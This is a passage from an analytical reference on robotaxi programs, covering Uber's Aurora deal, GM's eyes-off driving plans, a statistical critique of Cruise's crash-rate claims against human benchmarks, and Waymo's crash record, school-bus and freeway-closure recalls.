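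Under the terms in Uber's *Form 8-K* (2020), Uber would invest $400 million in cash in Aurora and end up with about 26% of it, though many reports called the deal a sale. Uber, the unit's employees and its other investors would together hold about 40%. Because the deal valued Aurora at $10 billion, Tech Brew's *Uber Offloads Self-Driving and Flying Taxi Units* (2020) put the unit's worth at about $4 billion, 45% less than the year before. That figure included Uber's cash, so the unit itself was worth closer to $3.6 billion.

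Uber lost control of the technology but could still profit from it, because Aurora agreed to work with Uber on putting self-driving cars on Uber's network. Aurora concentrated on trucks instead, and now runs them without drivers between Dallas and Houston. Uber found other suppliers, which let it sell robotaxi rides without paying to develop its own vehicle. Motional and Zoox both offer driverless rides through Uber's app in Las Vegas, and in March 2026 Rivian, an electric carmaker, agreed to supply Uber with up to 50,000 self-driving cars by 2031.

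### Why carmakers buy and why they leave

Carmakers bought or funded self-driving start-ups partly because they lacked the people to develop the technology themselves. They had outsourced much of their software to suppliers for decades, as car executives and analysts explained in Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026). Buying or funding a start-up was quicker than hiring hundreds of self-driving programmers one at a time, many of whom might not have wanted to work for a carmaker.

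Fear of being left out mattered too. If people gave up their cars for robotaxis, a carmaker without its own might sell fewer cars, and sell them to fleet operators with more bargaining power than individual buyers. Mathews describes Cruise as GM's chance to become a true rival to Tesla. A carmaker could also hope to build the robotaxis, which would bring its factories orders even if the taxi service only broke even. Hyundai makes the Ioniq 5 that Motional uses, and GM supplied Cruise's Bolts and planned to make the Origin.

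Chung Euisun, Hyundai's executive chair, admitted in December 2026 that his group was lagging behind Tesla and Chinese carmakers in self-driving. He said that cooperation between its hardware and software developers had slowed, and that Hyundai, as a traditional carmaker, had "somewhat different ways of thinking" that took time to reconcile. He expects the group to catch up in about two years.

Carmakers have left the robotaxi business mostly for financial reasons. Their shareholders judge them on each year's profit, and a robotaxi program can lose money for a decade before it earns any. Carmakers also worry about liability, because their name is on the robotaxi and on millions of other cars. When Uber's self-driving system killed someone, photographs showed a Volvo, although Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic braking.

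Features for privately owned cars avoid several of these problems, because the customer buys and maintains the car. According to the consultancy PwC, carmakers earn a margin of around 10% on vehicles, while margins on software-related services can reach 30% to 40%.

Carmakers can also sell these features in stages, starting with driver assistance on highways and adding eyes-off driving later. They can earn money at each stage, while a half-finished robotaxi earns very little.

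But this approach has had failures too. Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, dropped its eyes-off program, according to The Car Guide's *GM Promises Eyes-Off Autonomous Driving in 2028*. The few carmakers that have offered eyes-off driving, including Mercedes-Benz, have typically limited it to small areas and low speeds. Some executives doubt that enough buyers want it. Mathews asks whether people will pay for a self-driving car if they can call a robotaxi.

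### GM since Cruise

In October 2025, GM (2025) announced that it would introduce eyes-off driving in 2028 on the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an expensive electric SUV, starting on highways. Turquoise lights on the dashboard and outside mirrors will show when the system is driving. The system will use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and draws on work from both Super Cruise and Cruise, according to Axios' *GM plans "eyes-off" self-driving car system in AI advancement* (2025).

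GM has been rebuilding part of the self-driving operation it dismantled. The Next Web reported that by June 2026 GM had rehired about 100 former Cruise employees, including senior managers who returned to their old roles. In March, Rashed Haq, who runs GM's automation work, wrote in *Building the driver of the future* (Haq, 2026) that the company's cars were collecting data on public roads in several states. Haq wrote that GM's focus was "broader" than robotaxis because it wanted the technology in personal vehicles "at massive scale".

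On October 21, 2026, GM said it would extend eyes-off driving to its big pickups and other large SUVs, but gave no date. These are its most profitable vehicles and sell far better than the Escalade IQ. In September, the bank UBS had estimated that GM's digital revenue would grow from $3.2 billion in 2026 to $9.6 billion in 2036, or nearly 12% a year. GM also hopes its cars will one day run errands with nobody inside, according to *Forget DoorDash, GM Wants Your Next Car To Run Errands For You* (Chilton, 2026).

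Sterling Anderson, GM's chief product officer, has suggested that the same cars could later serve as robotaxis. Anderson once ran Tesla's Autopilot program and co-founded Aurora. In June 2026 he said GM would start with highways, then add main roads and city streets, until its operating domain matched that of a robotaxi company.

The plan spreads the cost over cars that GM is selling anyway, but leaves city driving, the hardest part, for last. Cruise spent years learning to drive among pedestrians, double-parked trucks and emergency crews, which are rare on highways. GM's cars could drive themselves well between cities and still be far from able to handle Fifth Street at night. A larger operating domain would not make the cars driverless either. GM would still have to decide when nobody needs to be in the driver's seat, and then pay for the remote assistance and recovery crews that Cruise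 needed.

### When a person is in the driver's seat

A person in the driver's seat can protect against the software's mistakes, but only while paying attention. After reviewing decades of research, the NTSB concluded in its Tempe report that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. People also get worse at it as the automation improves, because they stop expecting failures when failures are rare. Uber gave its safety drivers at least three weeks of training and banned phones, but one still watched television on her phone. A carmaker has much less control over its customers than Uber had over its safety drivers.

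Because the person in an eyes-off car isn't expected to watch for hazards, safety depends on how the car hands over control. Suppose an Escalade is doing 70 mph while the person in the driver's seat reads email, and the system detects roadworks that it can't handle. If that person needs ten seconds to look up, understand the scene and take the wheel, the car has to drive itself safely for more than 1,000 feet. If the person is asleep, it also has to reach a minimal risk condition without help, perhaps on a highway with no shoulder.

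A safety case for eyes-off driving therefore needs evidence about people as well as software. GM would have to show that the system recognizes its limits early enough, and that ordinary owners, including tired and distracted ones, take over in time. Tests with trained employees wouldn't establish that. A robotaxi has no driver to hand over to, so its developer has to show that the car can manage everything alone, including what happens after a crash. Having a person in the driver's seat helps after a crash, as Koopman argued about the dragging on Fifth Street.

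The handover also makes it harder to decide who is responsible. In Tempe, Uber designed its system to rely on the safety driver in an emergency, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash. A carmaker might similarly argue that its customer ignored a warning, and the customer might answer that the warning came too late.

GM's Super Cruise record is less useful for judging the safety of self-driving cars than its size suggests, because a driver was supposed to be watching during every mile. Customers had driven a billion miles with the system by April 2026, a dataset that The Next Web said few competitors could match. Those miles can show where the system struggles and how often people step in, but not directly how many crashes there would have been if nobody had been watching.

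### Is carmaker ownership the cause?

The table describes eight programs, counting nuTonomy as part of Motional. Carmakers controlled or mainly funded four of them (Cruise, Argo, Motional and Tesla's), and two of those four ended. Technology and ride-hailing companies started or bought the other four, and two of those owners, Uber and Lyft, also gave up their programs. By this measure, carmakers did no worse than the other owners.

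The result depends on how the companies are grouped. Someone who blames carmakers might leave out Tesla because it has always written much of its own software, and Uber and Lyft because neither had a profitable business to pay for the work. Of the five programs left, two of the three owned by carmakers ended, and neither of the two owned by technology companies did. But even if the type of owner made no difference, there would be a 30% chance (3/5 × 2/4) that the two programs that ended both belonged to carmakers, so five cases are too few to rule out luck.

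The comparison is also less fair because owners chose or built their companies. Alphabet's engineers had been working on self-driving for seven years when GM bought Cruise, then a start-up of about 40 people. Waymo may have survived because of that head start, and Cruise might have struggled under Alphabet too. A better test would compare two owners of the same company, and Motional comes closest to that. In 2024, its owners Aptiv and Hyundai presumably had much the same forecasts, but Aptiv, a parts supplier, stopped funding it while Hyundai, a carmaker, invested more.

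The size of the losses relative to the owner's profits may matter more than the owner's industry. In 2023, Cruise's adjusted loss reduced GM's earnings by about 18%. Alphabet's smaller ventures, which include Waymo, lost about $4 billion that year, reducing Alphabet's earnings by roughly 5%. Uber had no annual profit to draw on when it left the business. This can't be the whole explanation, since GM could have afforded to continue, but an owner will find it easier to wait for a program whose losses barely affect its results.

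A carmaker that gives up on robotaxis can move its engineers to features for the cars it already sells, as Ford and GM both said they would. Alphabet sells no cars, so closing Waymo would leave it with patents and little use for them. A carmaker therefore loses less by quitting and may quit sooner, which could explain some of the exits. Hyundai and Tesla have the same option and haven't taken it, although neither has yet had to keep a large driverless service running after a crash like Cruise's.

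## Whether Cruise crashed less often than human drivers

When Vogt declined to ground the fleet after the crash on Fifth Street, he cited Cruise's overall safety record. The company had published the main evidence for that record earlier in 2023. By February its cars had driven a million driverless miles, nearly all in San Francisco, and Cruise compared those miles with human driving in a similar setting. It reported 54% fewer collisions overall, 92% fewer in which its car was the main contributor, and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury.

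The cars had 36 collisions in that million miles. In five of them, a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a vehicle touched a Cruise car that was standing still. Only one of the 36 led to a reported injury. In that crash, a Cruise car turning left across traffic collided with a car that was going straight ahead in a turn-only lane, at more than 40 mph where the limit was 25. The police held the other driver responsible for the crash, which led to Cruise's 2022 recall.

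### The ride-hail benchmark

To estimate how many collisions human drivers would have had, Cruise needed a collision rate that included minor collisions. Police records miss many of these, and national averages combine driving in San Francisco with driving on empty rural highways. Cruise and GM therefore supported a study of ride-hail drivers by the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) and a similar institute at Virginia Tech. Carol Flannagan of UMTRI was the lead author. The study covered only the kind of roads where Cruise first planned to operate in San Francisco, according to UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023). Cruise announced the results on September 27, 2023, five days before the crash on Fifth Street.

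The researchers followed two fleets between 2016 and 2018. Michigan's fleet had 1,149 cars and drove 5.4 million miles in the study area. Virginia Tech's had 89 cars and drove about 416,000 miles, but its cars had more precise instruments. Some cars belonged to both fleets. The study counted both minor and serious crashes. For its injury comparison, Cruise used the crashes with an impact of at least 5 mph.

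Michigan's fleet had 36 crashes per million miles and Virginia Tech's had 50. The published benchmark of 64.9 is higher than both. According to Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*, the company itself developed the statistical model that combined the two fleets, to correct for crashes that either method had missed.

A correction like this can be legitimate. Suppose two methods monitor the same cars. One finds 10 crashes, the other finds 8, and 6 appear on both lists. The second method has found 6 of the first method's 10 crashes, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all crashes, its 8 imply a true total of about 13, although the two lists together contain only 12. But the estimate is sensitive to matching errors. If two records of the same crash give different times and the researchers treat them as separate crashes, the overlap falls to 5 and the estimated total rises to 16.

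In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) suspected that Flannagan's team might have counted some crashes twice because the records did not match exactly. They also objected that the team had a high-confidence rate for a small part of San Francisco but used a different, higher rate for the whole city. Both would make human drivers look worse. The mileage totals imply that cars in both fleets drove only about 228,000 miles. Even at the benchmark rate, they would have had about 15 crashes, so a few bad matches could have changed the result noticeably.

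With the new benchmark, Cruise raised its claims in *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* (2023) to 65% fewer collisions, 94% fewer in which Cruise was the main contributor and 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. A rate 65% below the new human rate of 64.9 is about 23 collisions per million miles, not 36. The earlier claim of 54% also implies about 23, because Cruise was then using a human rate of roughly 50. The comparison looked better because the human rate had gone up, while Cruise's count stayed the same.

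Cruise's sensors could detect "the lightest tap of a hand", which the instruments in the human drivers' cars would have missed. Cruise therefore left out 13 collisions to try to count only what both could detect. That is fair in principle, but Cruise decided which collisions to drop. With all 36 included, the reduction would have been 45%.

The other two claims rest on very few crashes. The 74% reduction is based on three Cruise crashes, and the 94% reduction on two. With three crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the true reduction runs from 25% to 95%. Cruise also assumed that human drivers were the main contributor in half of their crashes, because most crashes involve two vehicles and usually one driver is mainly responsible. In the Virginia Tech data, the share was slightly above half.

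The injury comparison is also inconsistent. The benchmark classed every human crash with a pedestrian or cyclist as serious, whatever the speed. Cruise had five such contacts, but its 74% reduction implies only three crashes. Counting those five and the crash with a reported injury would cut the reduction to 49%. Cruise might answer that the instruments in the human drivers' cars would not have detected someone bumping into a stationary car.

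### Comparisons by outside researchers

Chen and Shladover, at the University of California, Berkeley, used data that companies reported to California and to NHTSA. California's DMV paid for their work. This table covers only driving in San Francisco, excluding freeways.

| Fleet | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's human drivers, 2020 | 139.0 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
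| Self-driving cars with safety drivers, several companies, 2020–2022 | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless, September 2022 to August 2023 | 995,000 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless pilot, March 2022 to August 2023 | 461,000 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless paid service, June 2022 to August 2023 | 266,000 | 17 | 63.9 |

Whether Cruise crashed less often than human drivers depends more on the choice of benchmark than on Cruise's cars. The two Cruise rows together give 44 crashes, or 60.5 per million miles. That is about four times Uber's rate, but 7% below Flannagan's benchmark of 64.9 for human drivers.

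Chen and Shladover acknowledged that the comparison with Uber was uneven. Robotaxi companies had to report minor crashes that Uber drivers might not. Ride-hail drivers are also more likely than other drivers to be young and male and to work long hours, so they may crash more than the average motorist. Cruise's cars drove mostly at night, when there is less traffic. The researchers concluded that the samples were too small to show whether driverless cars were safer than human drivers.

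Chen and Shladover's comparison between Cruise and Waymo is fairer, because both companies reported driverless crashes under the same federal order. Cruise's rate was more than four times Waymo's. But the Cruise mileage can't be complete, because Chen and Shladover had 727,000 miles for a period ending in August 2023, and Cruise had already passed a million that February. They probably missed some crashes too. Cruise's own figures give a rate of 36 crashes per million miles before any filtering, more than twice Uber's rate and a little over half of Flannagan's.

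In 2024 Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, also compared robotaxi crash reports with human crash rates and concluded that Cruise's cars crashed more often than people did. Waymo's researchers objected to this kind of comparison because it counts almost every contact involving a robotaxi but leaves out the many human crashes that never reach official records. Kusano and colleagues (2023) preferred to compare crashes with a reported injury. Waymo's cars had 0.6 of these per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers.

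The objection from Kusano's team is sound, though the team had an obvious interest in the result. Until June 2025, NHTSA's Standing General Order required companies to report physical contact of almost any kind. California drivers generally need to report a crash to the police only if it causes an injury or at least $1,000 of damage, and they often don't report it even then. About half of all crashes involving human drivers go unreported, as do about a third of those that cause injuries, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

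The objection weakens Cummings's conclusion but doesn't show that Cruise was safer than human drivers. Someone still had to identify which of Cruise's crashes a human driver would have reported.

### Cruise's crashes in the federal data

In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study from July 2026, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which were police-reportable. Of Cruise's 141 crashes in the sample, they classed 33 as police-reportable and 17 as "maybe", and counted all 50 as possibly reportable. Cruise's cars were driverless in 41 of the 50, and 32 of those 41 crashes happened in San Francisco.

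The study gives severity and fault for the 41 driverless crashes in all cities.

| Highest injury | Crashes | Was the Cruise car the main contributor? | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | Yes | 6 |
| Minor | 5 | Maybe | 3 |
| Moderate | 3 | No | 32 |
| Serious | 2 | | |
| Unknown, but not fatal | 2 | | |

The most common type of crash, with 12 cases, was one car hitting the side of another at roughly a right angle. The Cruise car was stationary in 13 of the 41 crashes and struck the other party in only 6.

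These figures suggest that other people caused most of Cruise's crashes, but the researchers relied on descriptions written by the companies. Cruise's first reports on the Fifth Street crash left out the dragging. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found a related problem when an AI model classified federal crash reports from all operators. The coded damage data showed the self-driving car as the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified it that way in only 7 of them based on the companies' descriptions. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but they had the same descriptions to work from.

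A car that is hit from behind may still have driven badly. In later work on California's driverless cars, Cummings found "phantom braking", or braking for something that isn't there, according to Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025). If a robotaxi stops for no reason and a driver runs into it, a researcher may blame that driver even though a human driving the robotaxi would not have stopped.

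The federal files can also inflate Cruise's crash count, because GM and Cruise each had to report every Cruise crash. Anyone who counts filings instead of crashes will count many Cruise crashes twice. The IIHS researchers removed duplicates and updates for all companies, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents.

A search for driverless crashes can miss Cruise's because of how the company filled in its crash reports. Each report has a field for the type of driver or operator. Waymo enters "None" for a driverless car, but Cruise entered a code for a remote operator, perhaps because its staff could assist the car from elsewhere. A researcher who selects only "None" will therefore get almost nothing but Waymo crashes. Jang tried this on crashes from 2021 to 2024 and got 455 from Waymo and one from another company. Including the remote operator code added 120 more.

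Jang reports results with and without crashes that have the remote code, because the code could mean either remote assistance or a person driving the car from a distance, and the file does not separate the two. Leaving these crashes out gives the wrong answer for Cruise, whose remote staff advised cars that were steering themselves. The IIHS researchers included them. Otherwise, they would have lost all 41 of Cruise's police-reportable driverless crashes, 39% of the combined total for Cruise and Waymo.

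The researchers had records of 32 Cruise crashes in San Francisco but needed the company's driverless mileage there to calculate a crash rate. No federal rule requires companies to report mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that figures were available only for Waymo. California's rules required companies to report test mileage to the DMV each year, but not the mileage of cars in commercial deployment. Cruise had cars in both categories, and the CPUC collected paid-service mileage separately.

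### An estimate of the missing rate

The calculation in this part is this reference's own estimate, not a result published by the IIHS. It begins with the mileage that Cruise would have needed. Human drivers in the San Francisco urban area had 2.40 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 to 2024, excluding freeways. At that rate, 32 crashes would take

32 / 2.40 ≈ 13.3 million miles

Cruise crashed less often than human drivers in the region only if it drove more than 13.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, and public records account for about 3 million of them.

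| Cruise's driverless driving in California | Miles |
|---|---|
| Testing, December 2021 to November 2022 | At most 622,257 |
| Testing, December 2022 to November 2023 | 2,064,728 |
| Paid service, June 2022 to August 2023 | 266,021 |
| Total | About 2.95 million |

The first figure, from Self Drive News' *California Autonomous Vehicle Testing Reaches New Milestone*, is the total for all companies, so Cruise must have driven somewhat less. The second comes from The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). It is consistent with Cruise having driven 63% of the statewide total. The total is from California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024), and the 63% share is from Insurance Journal's *Driverless Cars Covered 5x More Test Miles in California in 2023* (2024). The third figure is the mileage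 that Chen and Shladover took from CPUC records.

Cruise's 32 crashes in 2.95 million miles come to 10.8 per million miles, about four and a half times the human rate. Chance could have made the count unusually high or low. If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. A count of 32 is then compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a long-run average of 21.9 to 45.2 crashes over the same distance, or 7.4 to 15.3 per million miles.

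The interval accounts for chance but not for mistakes in the mileage or in the choice of crashes. For example, the total leaves out paid driving after August 2023. To reach 13.3 million miles, 300 cars would have had to average about 27 mph around the clock from the start of September until the suspension on October 24, so the missing miles can't change the result in Cruise's favor. A more generous assumption is that all of the roughly five million miles Cruise claimed by then were driven in San Francisco, although some were driven in Austin, Phoenix and other cities.

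The IIHS count may also be too high because it includes the "maybe" crashes. The study does not give a separate figure for these crashes in San Francisco, but if they made up the same proportion there as in Cruise's other driverless crashes, about 21 of the 32 were clearly reportable.

| Assumptions | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 crashes, 2.95 million miles | 10.8 | 7.4–15.3 | 4.5 |
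| 21 crashes, 2.95 million miles | 7.1 | 4.4–10.9 | 3.0 |
| 32 crashes, 5 million miles | 6.4 | 4.4–9.0 | 2.7 |
| 21 crashes, 5 million miles | 4.2 | 2.6–6.4 | 1.8 |

Cruise's rate is above the human one even in the last row, which makes both assumptions in Cruise's favor. But 2.40 may be the wrong human rate to use. It covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Cruise's cars drove in the dense city. People probably crash more often per mile on those streets, which have more intersections, cyclists and double-parked trucks. To match Cruise's rate in the estimate with reported mileage, human drivers in its part of the city would have to crash four and a half times as often as in the wider area, which seems unlikely. To match the rate in the last row, they would only have to crash 1.8 times as often, which is quite possible.

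Chen and Shladover thought night driving gave Cruise an advantage because there were fewer other road users. But people on the road at 2 a.m. are more likely to be drunk. The federal mileage data for human drivers aren't divided by time of day, so nobody can properly adjust the benchmark for it.

Waymo was also running driverless cars in San Francisco, so its crash rate helps show how much the city's dense streets affected Cruise's. Using the same method, the IIHS researchers counted six possibly reportable Waymo crashes there in 2023, in 2.46 million miles. That is 2.4 per million miles, well below every estimate for Cruise in the table, though with only six crashes the true rate could have been as high as 5.3. The two companies did not drive identical routes or hours, but if difficult streets explained most of Cruise's rate, Waymo's should have been higher.

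The evidence therefore suggests that Cruise's driverless cars had more police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the region. It is less clear whether they crashed more often than human drivers on the same streets at the same hours. The claim that they crashed much less often depends on a benchmark Cruise helped produce and a crash count Cruise filtered itself.

### Injuries and deaths

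Injuries matter more than vehicle damage, but only 10 of the 41 driverless crashes led to a known injury. Assuming Cruise had driven about five million miles in all cities, that is 2 injury crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 3.7.

Human benchmarks lie on both sides of that estimate. The IIHS study found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco urban area. In Chen and Shladover's data, people claimed injuries in 24% of the Uber crashes inside the city, or 3.7 per million miles. Some claims may be doubtful, and an injury claim made to a company isn't the same as one in a police report. Ten crashes and two such different benchmarks aren't enough to tell whether Cruise was better or worse than human drivers at avoiding injuries.

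The comparison also favors Cruise because a robotaxi driving to its next customer has nobody inside to get hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least one person aboard. Among the more serious driverless crashes across all companies from 2021 to 2024, Jang found injuries in 14% of those with an empty self-driving car and 44% of those with passengers. Exposing fewer people to danger is a benefit, but it doesn't mean the car drives better.

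Cruise's cars had driven far too few miles to show whether they had fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers in the United States have had about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, a fleet would average about 0.06 fatal crashes in five million miles and have a 94% chance of having none. Even at ten times that rate, it would have a better than even chance of having none.

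Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a fatal crash. If its true rate is *r* per mile, the probability of such a clean record is

P(no fatal crashes) = e^(−rn)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After five million miles without a fatal crash, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate is 60 per 100 million miles, about 50 times the human rate. The fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to lower that bound to one per 100 million.

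Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, made this argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated a required distance of 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone and would need other methods.

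The requirement is also hard to meet, because a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only about a 5% chance of driving the 300 million miles without a fatal crash. One fatal crash would raise the upper bound to about 4.7 / *n*, and the fleet would then need about 470 million miles in total to reach the same level of confidence. A fleet only slightly safer than human drivers would probably fail, so the test mostly identifies fleets that are much safer.

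Using a local benchmark changes the distance required, but Cruise still had not driven far enough. In the four urban areas that the IIHS studied, human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes 4,895 times in about 222 billion miles on roads other than freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, counting each vehicle separately. Showing that Cruise matched that rate would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, more than 25 times the distance Cruise had driven.

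Only a much larger fleet can gather that kind of evidence. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026 (Jang, 2026, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*). By June, it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, enough to cover Cruise's 5 million in less than nine days.

Past miles help measure a fleet's current crash rate only if the cars still drive much as they did then. Cruise made fourteen major software releases during its first million driverless miles, or about one every 70,000 miles, so a single crash rate for that period averages versions that may have driven quite differently. If a company keeps changing its software at that pace, most of a 300-million-mile record will come from versions it no longer uses.

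## Whether a low crash rate is enough to justify deployment

Waymo has the long record that Cruise lacked. Its driverless cars have crashed much less often than human drivers on city streets, which would be a strong reason to keep them there by the standard Vogt applied to Cruise. But in 2025 and 2026 they also drove past stopped school buses and into freeway lanes closed for construction, and they kept doing both after Waymo updated their software to prevent it. In November 2026 California's DMV barred them from the state's freeways.

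### Waymo's record on city streets

Teoh and colleagues had no mileage for Cruise, but they could calculate a crash rate for Waymo because it publishes how far its driverless cars travel. They judged which of Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 were police-reportable, as they had for Cruise, ignoring damage to expensive sensors and the company's fame. Two of the three researchers had to agree on a classification, and all three discussed any cases left unresolved. Counting the "maybe" cases as reportable raises Waymo's crash rate.

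The data on human drivers came from police-reported crashes and federal mileage estimates for the same urban areas and years. It excluded freeways, where Waymo did not yet run driverless cars.

| Urban area | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
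| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction runs from 60% to 75%. Combining the cities doesn't exaggerate the reduction much. Waymo drove more than half of its miles around Phoenix. The human crash rate is highest there, partly because Arizona drivers must report crashes with as little as $300 of damage. But if human drivers had divided 50 million miles among the four areas as Waymo did, they would have had about 192 crashes, and Waymo's 64 are 67% fewer.

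The result for San Francisco is weaker because it is based on only 25 crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 4% to 58%. However, the comparison may understate how well Waymo's cars did in the dense city, because the human rate covers the whole urban area.

Waymo's cars had 14 crashes with a known injury, or 0.28 per million miles, which is 81% below the human rate of 1.49. But 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside to get hurt. If those cars had carried people, and their crashes had caused injuries as often as crashes of the occupied cars did, Waymo's rate would be about 0.58 per million miles, counting crashes with unknown injuries as injury crashes. The human rate, counted the same way, is 1.71. Waymo's rate would still be 66% lower, so empty seats explain only part of the difference.

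Jang found a larger effect in federal reports from all companies. Crashes of driverless cars were less likely to injure someone than crashes of human-driven cars, and empty cars explained about 42% of that difference.

None of the 64 crashes was fatal. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers on those streets would average about one in 50 million miles, so having none over that distance is not surprising.

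Waymo has driven much farther since. Its published mileage, which Jang used in a separate study of insurance pricing, had reached 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025. At its mid-2026 pace, Waymo has probably now passed 300 million. Jang also cites a study Waymo published on insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, other people made nine property damage claims and two injury claims against Waymo, 88% and 92% fewer than human drivers would have generated in the same areas. Claims are a useful check because they don't depend on how Waymo describes a crash to NHTSA.

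### Which crashes have become rarer

Jang compared how crashes divide by type for driverless cars and for human drivers. This comparison doesn't require mileage data, so it can include companies that publish none. An AI model sorted 828 crash reports from 2021 to 2024 into the categories that NHTSA uses for a national sample of human crashes. Jang then varied the definition of a reportable crash and kept only the differences that held under every definition.

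The share of driverless crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, as in a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, was 23% to 46% of the share for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, such as running into a pole, the driverless share was 19% to 56% of the human share. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind.

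These figures can't establish that driverless cars are safer, because a fleet that crashed ten times as often in every category would have the same shares. They do fit the IIHS results, in which Waymo had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile than human drivers and ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often. The rear-end result is based on two Waymo crashes, however. The crashes that have become rarest are mostly ones that tired, distracted or impatient people cause.

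IIHS president David Harkey said that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the current data system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues also caution that a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a deployment "safe". Their benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a fleet could beat it comfortably and still do worse than a sober, attentive driver.

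### Failures without collisions

Most of the official action against Waymo in 2025 and 2026 concerned events in which nobody was hurt.

| Failure | Official action | Vehicles covered |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on past a stopped school bus | Recall filed December 10, 2025 | 3,067 |
| Hitting a child near a school | NHTSA investigation opened January 28, 2026 | About 3,067 |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | Recall reported June 12, 2026 | 3,871 |
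| Passing school buses after the software fix | NHTSA query opened November 6, 2026 | 2,895 |
| Entering closed freeway lanes after the software fix | DMV freeway restriction, November 11, 2026 | Driverless cars in California |
| Entering closed freeway lanes after the software fix | Recall filed November 19, 2026 | 4,488 |
| Not staying stopped for police hand signals | Recall filed November 19, 2026 | 4,488 |

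Waymo's school bus fault began with a software update in August 2025 that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, the software sometimes classified a car stopping for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo updated every affected car by November 17. In its filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said it knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

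The incidents continued, and the NTSB is investigating several in Austin, including two on January 12 and 14, 2026. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA's new query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency has not yet concluded that the fix failed, and the later incidents may have had another cause. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

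On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica while parents were dropping off their children. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). A human driver might have hit the child too, but NHTSA is asking whether the car was cautious enough given the time of day, the crossing guard and the other children nearby. Koopman asked a similar question about the Cruise car on Fifth Street.

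There were more failures on freeways. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On April 11 and 19, 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones in Phoenix six times. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognize the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo started updating the cars on June 16 and began returning to freeways on June 25.

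The June update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones and slowed them down when they might be in one. But Waymo later reported at least eight more incidents between October 1 and November 6, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three cars also entered a construction closure on U.S. 101 near Burlingame. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates that incident to November 5, while Wilkins places a three-car incident a few days after another software update on November 6. Also on November 6, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280.

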